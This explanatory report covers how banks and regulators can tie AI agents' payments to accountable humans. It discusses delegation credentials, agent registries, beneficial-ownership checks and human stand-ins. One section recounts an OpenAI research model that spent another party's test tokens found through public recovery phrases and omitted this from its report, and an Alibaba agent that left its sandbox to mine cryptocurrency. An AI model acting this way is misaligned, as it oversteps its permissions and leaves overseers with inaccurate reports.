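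Some standards for AI agents do not cover authority. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note (Davidovic and Tourpe 2026), divides an agent's payment into three layers. In the first, the agent works out what the user wants and finds it. In the second, a control system authorizes the payment, and in the third, the money moves. The note places Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which gives agents and merchants a common language, in the first layer. An agent that uses this protocol correctly has therefore shown that it can shop, but not that anyone has allowed it to pay. The note also mentions the Agent Payments Protocol, one of several new standards for connecting agents with payment systems.

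Banks in several countries already operate something close to a delegation credential. Citi's *Agentic Commerce* points to electronic mandates such as UPI Autopay in India, PayTo in Australia and Pix Automático in Brazil. A customer uses a mandate to authorize a third party to take payments, and sets the amount, frequency and recipient. She can cancel it in her own banking app, which would solve Wells Fargo's problem of cancellations that the bank cannot see. The bank has also identified the holder of the account behind the mandate. But mandates suit regular bills better than an instruction to find the cheapest flight, because the customer has to name the recipient in advance.

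Meta's planned Poppy protocol, which would let an agent declare itself, could complement a credential but not replace one. A declaration alone doesn't identify the person who sent the agent, and a deceptive agent could omit it.

### What officials asked for in 2026

Officials and their advisers considered these questions between April and July 2026. They mostly agreed about the problem, but none required banks to demand a credential.

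Davidovic and Tourpe describe a change from "click-to-pay", where a person starts each payment, to "decide-to-pay", where an agent starts it under a mandate. They worry that an AI model can respond differently to the same request, while a payment system has to follow fixed rules and its payments are final. They would let the model choose what to buy and leave authorization and settlement to fixed rules. A bank that checks a payment against the limits in a delegation token follows this approach. Their note presents their views and does not prescribe policy.

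On 3 July the Monetary Authority of Singapore, with banks and financial technology companies, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it covers what an agent has authority to do, how a firm assesses each proposed action beforehand, and which records the firm keeps. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* says the framework also covers when a human must become involved. Baker McKenzie stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

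Agents' actions need to be checked as they happen because of their speed. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that agents act faster than people can practically intervene, so financial firms need safeguards that keep the agents within mandates the firms have set. This describes a firm supervising agents it controls, where the principal is known from the start. It is less useful to a bank when a stranger's agent has logged in with a customer's password.

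Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England also called it unrealistic to rely on a human for every action an agent takes, in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. For payments, she asked how users can securely give consent that covers many transactions, and who is liable when one of them is mistaken or fraudulent. She also wanted authorities to prevent "walled gardens", in which each technology company and payment system has its own protocol. Other banks would learn nothing from a credential that only one company's partners could read.

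The British proposal comes closest to asking for a credential. Harriet Rees and Rohit Dhawan, executives at Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group, wrote the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) as independent AI Champions for the UK government. The government published the plan on 14 July and accepted their recommendations. Recommendation 10 calls for a "trust framework" for payments by agents, with legal rules that assign responsibility and settle disputes, "Know Your Agent" protocols for establishing an agent's identity, and common technical standards for authentication. Rees and Dhawan want industry to develop practical standards first, with changes to the law where necessary. The Treasury released its consultation on payment services regulation on 14 July too, as Freshfields notes, and they see it as the opportunity to set up the framework.

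Recommendation 10 leaves open whether an agent's identity must lead to a human being. Incode's *What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent* argues that the standards in the IMF note verify the agent and the mandate but not the human behind them. Incode sells identity checks and would benefit if regulators agreed. But the KYAPay draft supports its criticism, because a token can comply with the draft while identifying the principal only by an email address.

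### A registry of agents and their owners

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorization, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether the authority was validly granted. For example, an employee might give an agent a key to the company's account without having any right to do so, and the key and any token based on it would still work.

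Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry. It would list each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons, so an agent of uncertain ownership could not have a proper entry. Machine-readable legal terms would set out what the agent may do, and software would apply them each time the agent acts. Withdrawing an agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. They also count an agent's copies of itself as agents, so a program that copied itself to another server would fall under the same rules as the original.

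A registry would help an investigator most when an agent's principal has lapsed or its ownership is disputed. If someone keeps it up to date, a registry can show who is responsible today, whereas a token shows only what somebody once signed. If entries expired unless owners renewed them, an abandoned agent would drop off the registry even if nobody noticed that its owner had gone.

A registry is limited because it only affects agents that need admission somewhere. An unregistered agent could still deal with people who don't ask for registration, or move funds on a blockchain. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they leave open the question of testing it in practice.

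A more basic problem is that a "legal person" can be a company, and Agarwal and Jones also allow the principal to be an organisation. Two companies that own each other and leave every decision to a program could satisfy both designs, although no human answers for either company. To rule this out, the registry or the token issuer would have to find the people who control the company, as a bank must when it looks for beneficial owners.

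### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential shows that someone who controlled a particular key authorized a particular agent to act within stated limits, and that the authorization was still in force when the bank checked. This is relevant to all four parts of accountability but is not enough to establish any of them.

| Part of accountability | What a valid credential adds | How it can mislead |
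|---|---|---|
| A real person exists | An issuer has vouched for somebody | The issuer checked only an email address, or accepted a false identity |
| The person knows of the account | Somebody signed with the principal's key | A thief has the key |
| The person can stop it | The authority expires or can be withdrawn | The principal has lost her login, or the bank does not check for withdrawals |
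| The law can reach the person | There is a name or address to start from | The address is out of date, or belongs to an empty company |

So the bank should ask who checked the principal's identity, how, and how recently. South and colleagues allow the link to the principal to be anything from an email account to a much stronger digital identity, and the mathematics is equally sound either way. If the plumber in the example had opened his account under an invented name, every signature would still match, but the bank would have traced the agent to a person who doesn't exist.

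At present, the bank can infer even less from a missing credential. Davidovic and Tourpe describe the use of agents in payments as early and limited, and Agarwal and Jones mention only early deployments of their tokens. The agents that American banks blocked in October generally had a customer's permission, but their only evidence of it was a password.

The likelihood ratio shows how this would change as credentials spread. Let *c* be the share of legitimate agent-run accounts that have a valid credential, and *g* the share among agent-run accounts with no accountable principal. The likelihood ratio of a missing credential is then:

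**likelihood ratio = (1 − g) / (1 − c)**

| Legitimate accounts with a credential (*c*) | Ratio if no account without a principal has one | Ratio if they have one half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 10.5 |

These shares are illustrative. When 2% of honest customers use credentials, a missing credential is almost useless as evidence. It becomes informative only when nearly all honest customers use them. An automation flag, however, loses its value as honest customers adopt agents.

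The table also shows why the issuer's checks matter. At 95% adoption, the likelihood ratio for a missing credential falls from 20 to about 10 if accounts without a principal obtain credentials half as often as honest ones. The ratio for a valid credential, *g*/*c*, is then one half, so a bank that saw one would halve the odds that nobody answered for the account. If careless issuers gave credentials to everyone who asked, *g* would equal *c*, and the bank would learn nothing from whether an account had one.

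### When a known principal's agent acts without permission

Some agents have a principal who is easy to find, but do things that nobody authorized. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI spent someone else's cryptocurrency. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September and published an account on its alignment research blog. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* and Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* report what the company found.

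The model, from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, had to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and deploy smart contracts. It was to use Sepolia, a network where developers test Ethereum blockchain software with tokens that have no monetary value. OpenAI had not given it a wallet with any tokens, and it could not get any from the services that give them away. It then wrote a script that generated wallet addresses from publicly known recovery phrases, which are series of words from which anyone can recreate a wallet's keys. After checking 362 addresses, the model found a wallet with enough tokens and used them to complete its task.

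The model's recorded reasoning includes the question of whether this was ethical and the conclusion that the tokens were effectively abandoned and worthless anyway. Its final report did not mention whose tokens it had spent or how it had found them. OpenAI itself criticized the model for relying on its own judgment about likely harm instead of the account holder's permission. The company says it has since added safeguards against live internet access in such cases and a check that alerts its security staff if a model gets through.

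The harm was negligible, and the incident does not show that the model would have taken real money, because it relied on the tokens being worthless. The incident does show that a correct key proves little, since a blockchain accepts any transaction with a valid signature, as this one had. Even a delegation token would have been useless if it required only a signature with the wallet's key, because everyone who knew the phrase could have produced one. South and colleagues avoid this by making the principal log in to an identity provider first.

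The detail missing from the model's report also matters to investigators. A bank that asked the agent what it had done would have received an account of a completed task without that detail. The spending was visible in the blockchain's records, but OpenAI discovered the lack of permission only by comparing the model's actions with its instructions. An investigator likewise needs a transaction record that the agent did not write and a record of what the principal allowed.

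Alibaba's ROME agent used computing power without permission, rather than somebody's wallet. It was being trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and is rewarded for success. According to the LessWrong post, the agent went beyond its sandbox unprompted and began using graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning new coins by performing calculations. Here too the developer was known. But mining needs no customer, shop or bank, so nobody outside had occasion to ask for a credential. Only the owner of the processors could have noticed that they were being misused.

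Once the principal is known, the next question is what precautions it owed. On 16 November 2026 California filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*. Blycha and colleagues report that the lawsuit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. These claims are unproven, as are any in Arizona's investigation of 18 November, for which no details have been published.

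An ordinary customer is more likely to ask who pays for an unwanted purchase. South and colleagues discuss the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission to perform. They consider it uncertain how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents. In one case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. It lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's own service.

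A credential could protect both sides in such a dispute. Take the agent that was supposed to buy printer paper but also ordered design software. If it has only its principal's password, the seller can plausibly claim to have relied on appearances. If it presents a token limited to stationery, the seller can see that the order is outside the agent's authority and should refuse it.

Banks that agreed to perform the check would also have a reason to do it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, sometimes lets a party avoid the consequences of an error if the other side skipped an agreed security procedure that would have caught it. South and colleagues see their credential as the digital equivalent of such a procedure. If a court agreed, a bank that had promised to check an agent's limits and then ignored them might have to bear the loss.

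## Checking that the named owner exists

An agent's credential often traces back to a company, and a company can answer for an account only if there are people behind it. A bank that takes on a company as a customer has to find those people. It nearly always gets a name, even if only a senior manager's, but that name may not belong to an owner or even to a real person.

### How a bank looks for an owner

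*CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), from the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes a procedure for American banks that differs slightly from the FATF's. A bank must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, and also one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive or treasurer. It must identify this manager even if it has found owners, so it identifies between one and five people in total.

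When companies own other companies, the bank multiplies the percentages along each chain and adds up the results for each person. In FinCEN's example, Betty owns 20% of the customer through one company and 16⅔% through another. Neither stake reaches 25%, but together they come to 36⅔%, so she is a beneficial owner. Carl and Diane are not beneficial owners because they own only 16⅔% each.

Suppose a company called Northgate applies for an account. Two holding companies own it, Alder with 60% and Birch with 40%, and four shareholders own the holding companies.

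| Shareholder | Stake in the holding company | Share of Northgate | Owner whom the bank must identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, an engineer | 40% of Alder | 24% | Nobody, because she falls just short of 25% |
| A family trust | 60% of Alder | 36% | The trustee, which may be another company |
| A company listed on a US stock exchange | 70% of Birch | 28% | Nobody, because the rule exempts owners of this type |
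| A charity | 30% of Birch | 12% | Nobody, because the stake is too small and a charity has no shareholders |

The four shares add up to 100%, nothing about the structure is irregular, and the bank can fully comply with the rule without identifying any human as an owner. *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, in eCFR's online copy of the federal rules, allows for this by defining the owners as "each individual, if any" with a large enough stake. It also names the trustee as the beneficial owner of a trust's stake without requiring the trustee to be human.

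The bank would get further by looking for who controls Northgate than by calculating percentages of ownership. The trustee can outvote Maria at Alder, so it decides how Alder votes all of its 60% of Northgate, and whoever directs the trustee also directs Northgate. But this search can also fail to reach a person. A program might make the trustee's decisions, or Alder might be wholly owned by a company that Alder itself owns, in which case the bank could trace the shares in a circle without ever finding a person.

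Northgate must still name somebody who runs it. FinCEN expects this person to be a high-level official with access to information about the company's daily business, and does not allow a nominee. However, whoever opens the account supplies the names of the manager and the owners, and only has to certify them to the best of their knowledge. The bank may rely on this certification unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it, and FinCEN does not expect the bank to investigate the ownership structure independently. The bank has to verify the identity of the people named, but the standard of proof is lower than for an ordinary customer, because it may accept a photocopy of a driving licence, which it could not accept from a person opening their own account.

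### Ownership registers in late 2026

The customer supplies the names, so a bank or an investigator would want to check them against an independent record. The United States had begun to build one under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. The Treasury stopped enforcing this requirement against American companies in March 2025. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026.

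Few companies still have to report their owners. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must report their foreign owners but not their American ones, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over the change on 27 October. In their complaint, they put the number of companies that must report at under 30,000, compared with more than 32 million under the original law, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*. The states also argue that the remaining foreign companies can avoid reporting by setting up an American subsidiary.

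FinCEN also plans to delete, by February 2027, the information Americans have already reported (National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*). The states have asked the court to prevent this while their case continues. In November, two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, filed their own suit to save roughly 15 million company records (CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*). They argue that the police cannot know in advance which companies they will need to investigate, so the information is useful only if somebody has already collected it. The Treasury answers that the requirement burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that dropping it does not harm national security.

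Banks' duties are separate from this register and remain in force, although FinCEN relaxed them in February 2026. A bank may now identify a company's owners when the company opens its first account instead of at every new account. It must check again if it learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or if its own risk procedures require it. A company whose only owner died last year could therefore open another account without the bank noticing the death, unless something else prompted it to ask.

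#### The United Kingdom

Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Companies House, which keeps the national register of companies, used to accept the names that companies sent it. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, have had to verify their identity. *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force*, an official notice, describes this as a compulsory part of setting up a company. Existing directors and owners had a year's transition. *Verify your identity for Companies House* lists the documents people can use to verify online: a biometric passport from any country, a British photo driving licence or one of several residence documents. They can also verify through an authorised firm, such as an accountant.

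By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House had counted 12.18 million verified appointments, or 85.55% of those due. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* notes that one person may hold several appointments, or roles, so the number of verified people is smaller.

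The checks stop where a chain like Northgate's becomes hard to follow. A company can be a director of another company or hold significant control over it, and Mondaq's *Company Law* series reports that Companies House will introduce checks on such companies, and on limited partnerships, only "at a later date". A subsequent article in the series gives November 2027 as the earliest date for checks on people who file documents on a company's behalf. A person with significant control who has died does not have to be verified either, which is sensible but means that a company can have a lapsed principal and still comply.

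#### The European Union

European Union countries keep their own registers. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened them to the general public. A 2024 directive instead gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. How easily investigators can see the same kind of record may therefore vary by country.

When a bank finds no beneficial owner, it usually records a senior manager instead. Regulation 2024/1624, due to apply from July 2027, improves on this practice. The bank will have to record that it found no owner and identify the senior managers separately, so anyone who opens the file later can see why the managers are named.

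EU law also requires member states to allow remote incorporation for at least private limited companies, and in Estonia it takes under two hours, Knobel notes in ACAMS Today. He worries that a program could supply a false name and a fabricated passport image if every step takes place online.

### Undisclosed, unchecked and unconfirmed owners

When a file marks an account's owner as "unverified", it can mean that nobody named an owner, that nobody checked the named owner, or that somebody checked and could not confirm that the person exists. Investigators often treat these as the same finding, but only a failed check is strong evidence that the owner is fictitious.

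A company's failure to disclose its owner in the American register is almost no evidence that the owner is fictitious, because more than 99.9% of the companies originally covered no longer have to report. Even if every company with a fictitious owner were missing from the register, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.999, or about 1.001. A company's refusal to answer its bank would be stronger evidence, since the bank's own rule requires the information. An investigator should also find out whether there was anything to disclose, since Maria's name, for example, would not appear in Northgate's bank file even if everyone had been honest.

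An unverified owner is slightly better evidence, at least in Britain, where only about 14.5% of the appointments due were still unverified in November 2026. If this is roughly the rate among legitimate companies, and if no invented person ever passed the check, an unverified appointment would have a likelihood ratio of about 7 (1/0.145). If half of the invented people passed, the ratio would be 3.5. It should rise as the backlog clears. If only 1% of legitimate appointments were unverified, it would be 100 if no invented person passed and 50 if half did.

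A director can be unverified for ordinary reasons, and the first people British courts convicted of acting as directors without verification undoubtedly existed. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* reports that one woman took part in board decisions and signed the company's accounts, and completed the check about nine months late, shortly before her court date. Another director signed and delivered accounts while unverified. The court fined a third director, who had verified his own identity, for not taking reasonable steps to stop his colleague from acting. The fines ranged from £80 to £307.

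An owner whom the bank has tried and failed to confirm is different from one whom nobody has checked. According to FinCEN, a bank can check an owner without documents by contacting the owner, comparing the details with other sources, asking other banks for references, or obtaining a financial statement. It must also have a procedure for when it cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows who the owner is. The most useful check is probably to contact the owner through a telephone number or address that the bank found itself, since anyone who invented an owner would also have supplied the owner's contact details.

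Some failed checks are stronger evidence than others. If a bank asks a foreign passport office about a passport and gets no reply, it has learned very little. If the office replies that it never issued a passport with that number, the bank has good evidence of a forgery or at least a serious error. An investigator who is told only that the bank "could not verify" the owner should ask which of these happened.

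The bank may no longer have a record of how it verified the owner. Under the regulation reproduced in eCFR, a bank must keep the owner's identifying details until five years after the account closes, but it must keep its description of how it verified them for only five years after making that record. If an account has been open for eight years, the bank may have a name and date of birth but no record of how anyone checked them. The investigator then has to treat the owner as unchecked and start the verification again.

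### How well the checks work

The best-known test of these rules is *Global Shell Games*, a field experiment that the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman reported in 2012 and expanded into a book in 2014. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that sell companies, in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to obtain proof of a customer's identity. The researchers varied the emails so that some customers appeared low-risk while others had traits associated with corruption or terrorism. Some emails mentioned the rules, and some offered to pay extra to avoid them.

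In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity document. Firms in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, but offering them extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

The experiment is old, and Britain, in particular, has changed its rules since. It measured only what firms wrote in emails, so it may have missed some that would have asked for a passport before completing a sale. On the other hand, it counted any firm that asked for a passport as compliant, even if the firm could not have spotted a forged one.

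Registers have had similar trouble. *The Companies We Keep*, a 2018 analysis of the British register by the campaign group Global Witness, found more than 4,000 beneficial owners listed as under two years old. Most were presumably real adults with mistyped birth dates, but Companies House had accepted the entries, so it would probably have accepted a plausible invented owner too.

ABC Money reports that the new British checks have led to over 75,000 corrections to personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. Companies House also says that better detection prevented more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations. It is hard to derive an accuracy rate from these figures. The corrections come mainly from real people, since a person must exist to correct their own birth date, and the count of blocked incorporations leaves out suspicious ones that succeeded.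 A better test would be to take a random sample of verified owners and try to reach each of them independently.

#### Forged documents and invented people

AI has made false documents cheaper. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examines how North Korea and Iran evade sanctions. Arnold writes that generative AI can produce driving licences, bank statements and ship registrations in bulk, with details that match across documents. It can also build synthetic identities, which mix real and made-up information, and give them a social media history and records of invented parents.

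This removes a clue that investigators have relied on. Someone has to file the paperwork for every shell company, and Arnold says that mistakes are a common way of getting caught. For example, several errors in the registration of a ship called the MT Koti led United Nations investigators to evasion networks they hadn't known about. A program that fills in hundreds of forms accurately would leave fewer of these clues. Shared addresses, directors and service providers would still connect the companies unless the program varied those too, which Arnold thinks it could.

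He doesn't say how often forged documents get past banks, and some of what he describes is a forecast. FinCEN saw an increase in 2023 and 2024 in financial firms' reports of suspected deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice. But these reports include only the attempts that firms noticed, and their number may have risen because firms learned what to look for. They aren't a reliable guide to how many invented owners now hold accounts.

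False identities can deceive even employers, who have every reason to know whom they are paying. North Korean IT workers abroad have used fraudulent documents and local helpers to get remote jobs, and one American helper's scheme placed them at 309 companies in the United States. This fraud had little to do with AI, but Arnold reports that such workers have more recently used AI to write their applications and disguise their faces in live video interviews, so a video call is weaker evidence of identity than it once was.

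### Whether a company can lawfully have no human owner

An owner might also be missing because there never was one. Shawn Bayern set out how this could happen in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common American form of business whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like in an operating agreement. His argument has four steps:

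1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves a company with property and contracts but no members.

Under the uniform act on which many states base their law, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two LLCs and make each the only member of the other. Both would then have a member, though not a human one.

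Critics accept that the words of the statutes may permit this but doubt that judges would. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about the legal status of AI systems, argued in 2018 that the drafters never meant to allow companies without people and that courts should not read the statutes as if they had. LoPucki thought the arrangement was feasible and expected states that compete for incorporation fees to be reluctant to forbid it. Bayern's literal reading is plausible, but no court seems to have ruled on it, so a founder who relied on it with a lot of money would be taking a serious risk.

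Even if Bayern is right that the company he describes can lawfully exist, it would have trouble at an American bank. The bank's rules require the company to name a person who runs it, and it could not do so truthfully, so a bank that applies the rules honestly should reject the account. The company would have to give a false name, find a stand-in, or do without a bank.

Banks have the technical means to serve a company with nobody in it, and only the law on customer due diligence stops them. Fagan cites Bayern's observation that a bank could allow transactions between accounts on proof of a passcode, without any person's name on the accounts.

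#### Assigning an owner afterwards

Fagan would give ownerless software an owner. If the program sits on a physical server that only one person or firm uses, the server's owner would also own the program under an old doctrine called accession, which assigns property to the owner of whatever it is attached to. If the program runs in a cloud company's data centre, he would award it to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. If the program is worth less than the effort of capturing it, the government or a charity could pay a bounty.

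Fagan offers this rule as an answer to the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested that nobody owns an AI agent that another agent created without instructions. The rule has clear merits for the future, since someone would pay the taxes and could turn the program off. It does less for an investigator who wants to know who was responsible for last year's payments, because the new owner had nothing to do with them. Rewarding whoever gets into a program first is also risky, because its owner may only be ill or careless with paperwork. A bank should not treat holding the keys as proof that someone was entitled to them.

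#### One verified human for every company

To prevent companies from having no real person behind them, Knobel proposes in ACAMS Today that each company have one verified human when it is formed and whenever its ownership changes. He adds conditions meant to make the check hard to fake. The person might have to live in the country and appear in person, for example at a police station or a bank. A licensed professional, who could lose their licence for a false confirmation, could confirm that the person is real. Knobel would suspend remote company formation until there are reliable ways to tell whether a video is genuine.

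The check at each change of ownership matters because of shelf companies, which suppliers form in advance to sell later. Without that check, a program could buy a company that a real person had set up years before. The rule would also catch two companies that own each other, since one of them would have to present a real person.

Like Knobel's scheme, the British one checks people at incorporation and on new appointments, and the 12 million verified appointments suggest that checks on this scale are practical. It differs mainly in letting people verify themselves online, which Knobel would not yet trust. His version would cost more and would burden many honest founders, particularly those who live abroad.

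Neither scheme would detect an owner's death if the shares were not transferred. The simplest remedy would be to repeat the check every year or two, much as a short expiry date limits the life of a delegation token. Someone else may also have hired the verified person to appear as the owner, and no test of existence can detect that.

### Most owners who cannot be confirmed have nothing to do with AI

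People had reasons to hide behind companies long before AI. Arnold describes a North Korean, Kim Chol Sok, who used fake passports and national identity documents to operate several hotels, restaurants and casinos in Cambodia, and whose profits supported his country's weapons programmes. An investigator who checked the owner on file would have found a fictitious person. But humans managed the businesses throughout, so looking for an AI system behind them would have wasted time.

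Others have lawful reasons for privacy. A woman who has left a violent husband may not want her address in a public register, and American companies may now lawfully keep their owners' names out of FinCEN's database. Some honest customers also lack the right papers. Someone without a passport or any of the other listed documents can't use the British online check and has to prove their identity another way. If an owner has neither a home nor a business address, FinCEN lets a bank accept the address of a relative or another contact.

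The numbers support the objection. Take again a bank with ten million accounts, 100 of which have no accountable principal. Suppose a thorough check fails to confirm the owner of 60 of these, and also fails for 0.5% of the legitimate accounts. The likelihood ratio is 120, far higher than for an automation flag at a bank where most customers use software. But the check would also fail for about 50,000 legitimate accounts, so only about one in 830 of the accounts that failed it would have no accountable principal. These rates are illustrative, but under any realistic rates the bank would not be justified in treating every customer who failed the check as a criminal, and it would have even less reason to treat them all as machines.

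The objection is a good reason not to name a culprit too early, but the finding still matters. A bank needs to know who its customer is whether the false passport hides a sanctioned businessman, a tax evader or a program, and it can ask the same questions in each case. The customer without papers can usually answer them another way, such as by visiting a branch, naming an employer or landlord, or asking her accountant to vouch for her. The bank can then record how it confirmed her identity.

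If the bank cannot find anyone after such attempts, it has grounds to restrict the account and report its suspicions. The report should state what the bank tried and what it found, for example that the passport office had no record of the number and that the listed address was an empty shop. It should not state that an AI system owns the account, because that would need evidence about who or what makes the decisions. A forged passport is not enough, since either a person or an AI system could have ordered it.

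## Telling a real owner from a stand-in

A stand-in is a real person whose name is on an account that someone or something else controls. The stand-in's passport is genuine, and they live at the address on file, answer the phone and may be willing to visit a branch. Checking identity documents can expose a forgery, but it can't show that the stand-in isn't in control. The bank has to look at how the person relates to the account.

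### Nominees, mules and borrowed names

A professional nominee is paid to serve as a company's director, or to hold its shares, on behalf of someone else. This is often lawful. Some countries require a company to have a resident director, so foreign founders hire one, and other founders want to keep their names off a public register. A nominee need not weaken accountability if the bank learns who gives the instructions and checks that person too. The bank can ask to see the nominee agreement, and it can ask when the nominee last met the client, because a nominee who has only received emails can't say whether a human wrote them.

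Money mules usually have no agreement to show. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, describe a mule as an ordinary bank customer who receives money she did not earn and forwards it or withdraws it as cash. Some take a cut, and many answered a job advertisement or did a favour in return for a promised commission. A few never learn what their account was for. In India, a government registry has sent banks the details of more than two million suspected mule accounts.

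Other people lend their whole identity, like the student who opened an account for a fee and handed over the login. The borrower can then open accounts or take jobs in the lender's name, and the lender may do nothing more.

### People hired by AI agents

An AI agent can now advertise for human help. On the website RentAHuman, people list their skills and hourly rates, and agents hire them for physical tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent that needed a human name for an account could look there for someone to provide one.

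It is unclear how much agents use the site. The company claims that more than 500,000 people have registered, but heise online's *Rent a human* notes that humans write some of the requests, and that some tasks are nonsense that probably serves to feed the hype. When the site was claiming over 70,000 sign-ups, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, and only 13% of users had connected a wallet, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*. On the website of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, RentAHuman says its live deployments include collecting data for robotics companies and an experiment with a laundromat managed by an AI. The company's claims make it plausible that software can hire people for errands such as taking photographs in shops and picking up supplies, but these errands are different from holding a bank account for a stranger.

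JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that when an agent hires a worker, the contract has to belong to somebody, such as the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. An investigator who finds a stand-in hired this way can therefore ask the platform who holds the hiring account, and begin the same checks on that account holder.

### North Korea's remote IT workers

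The best-documented stand-ins worked for North Korea. Sanctions cut the country off from the American financial system, so it has sent thousands of programmers abroad to take remote jobs under American names and send their wages home. Gerut (2025), in *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs*, cites a United Nations estimate that the scheme earns North Korea between $250 million and $600 million a year. The victims were mostly employers, but like the bank, they had an acceptable person on file while somebody else was at the keyboard.

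Christina Chapman, the helper whose scheme reached 309 American companies, mainly lent her home. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of his company. Employers sent their new staff's laptops to her address. She logged in and let the workers connect from abroad, so that they appeared to be in the United States. She also deposited their pay cheques in her own bank account. The workers had stolen most of the names they used, so those employees were closer to fictitious owners. Chapman, by contrast, was the real holder of her bank account, but the money passing through it was for other people.

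Minh Vong, who worked at a nail salon in Maryland and had no experience in software, lent his name to a man in Shenyang, China. In 2023 a Virginia company hired Vong as a developer after he held up his own driving licence and passport in a video interview, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. The man in Shenyang did the work, which was for the Federal Aviation Administration.

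Three other men, one of them a serving soldier, lent their identities to remote workers in a North Korean sanctions evasion scheme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* lists video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting among the checks the workers passed with the men's help. CyberScoop reports that two of the men took drug tests for the workers.

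Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang set up companies with bank accounts but no employees to make the workers look like staff of legitimate American businesses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The table compares the four cases. The totals for Chapman come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), and her fees from Fortune (2025).

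| Helpers | Identities | Companies deceived | Money the scheme brought in | What the helpers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 68 stolen | 309 in the US, 2 international | Over $17 million | $176,850 |
| Wang and Wang | At least 80 stolen | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 among six people |
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | Their own | Not stated | About $1.28 million | At least $59,347 among three people |
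| Vong | His own | At least 13 | Over $970,000 | Not stated |

Prosecutors have continued to bring such cases. A court sentenced two more men who had hosted laptops, the seventh and eighth in five months by the U.S. Department of Justice's count.

#### What gave them away

Vong's documents never failed a check. His employer fired him after it applied for a security clearance for him and learned that he might have a second job. Afterwards, Gerut reports, the chief executive showed Vong's picture to the senior developer who had conducted the first interview. The developer said this was neither the man he had interviewed nor the man who had joined the daily meetings. Each interviewer had taken a screenshot, and the two showed different people. The company had had both since the spring, but nobody had compared them.

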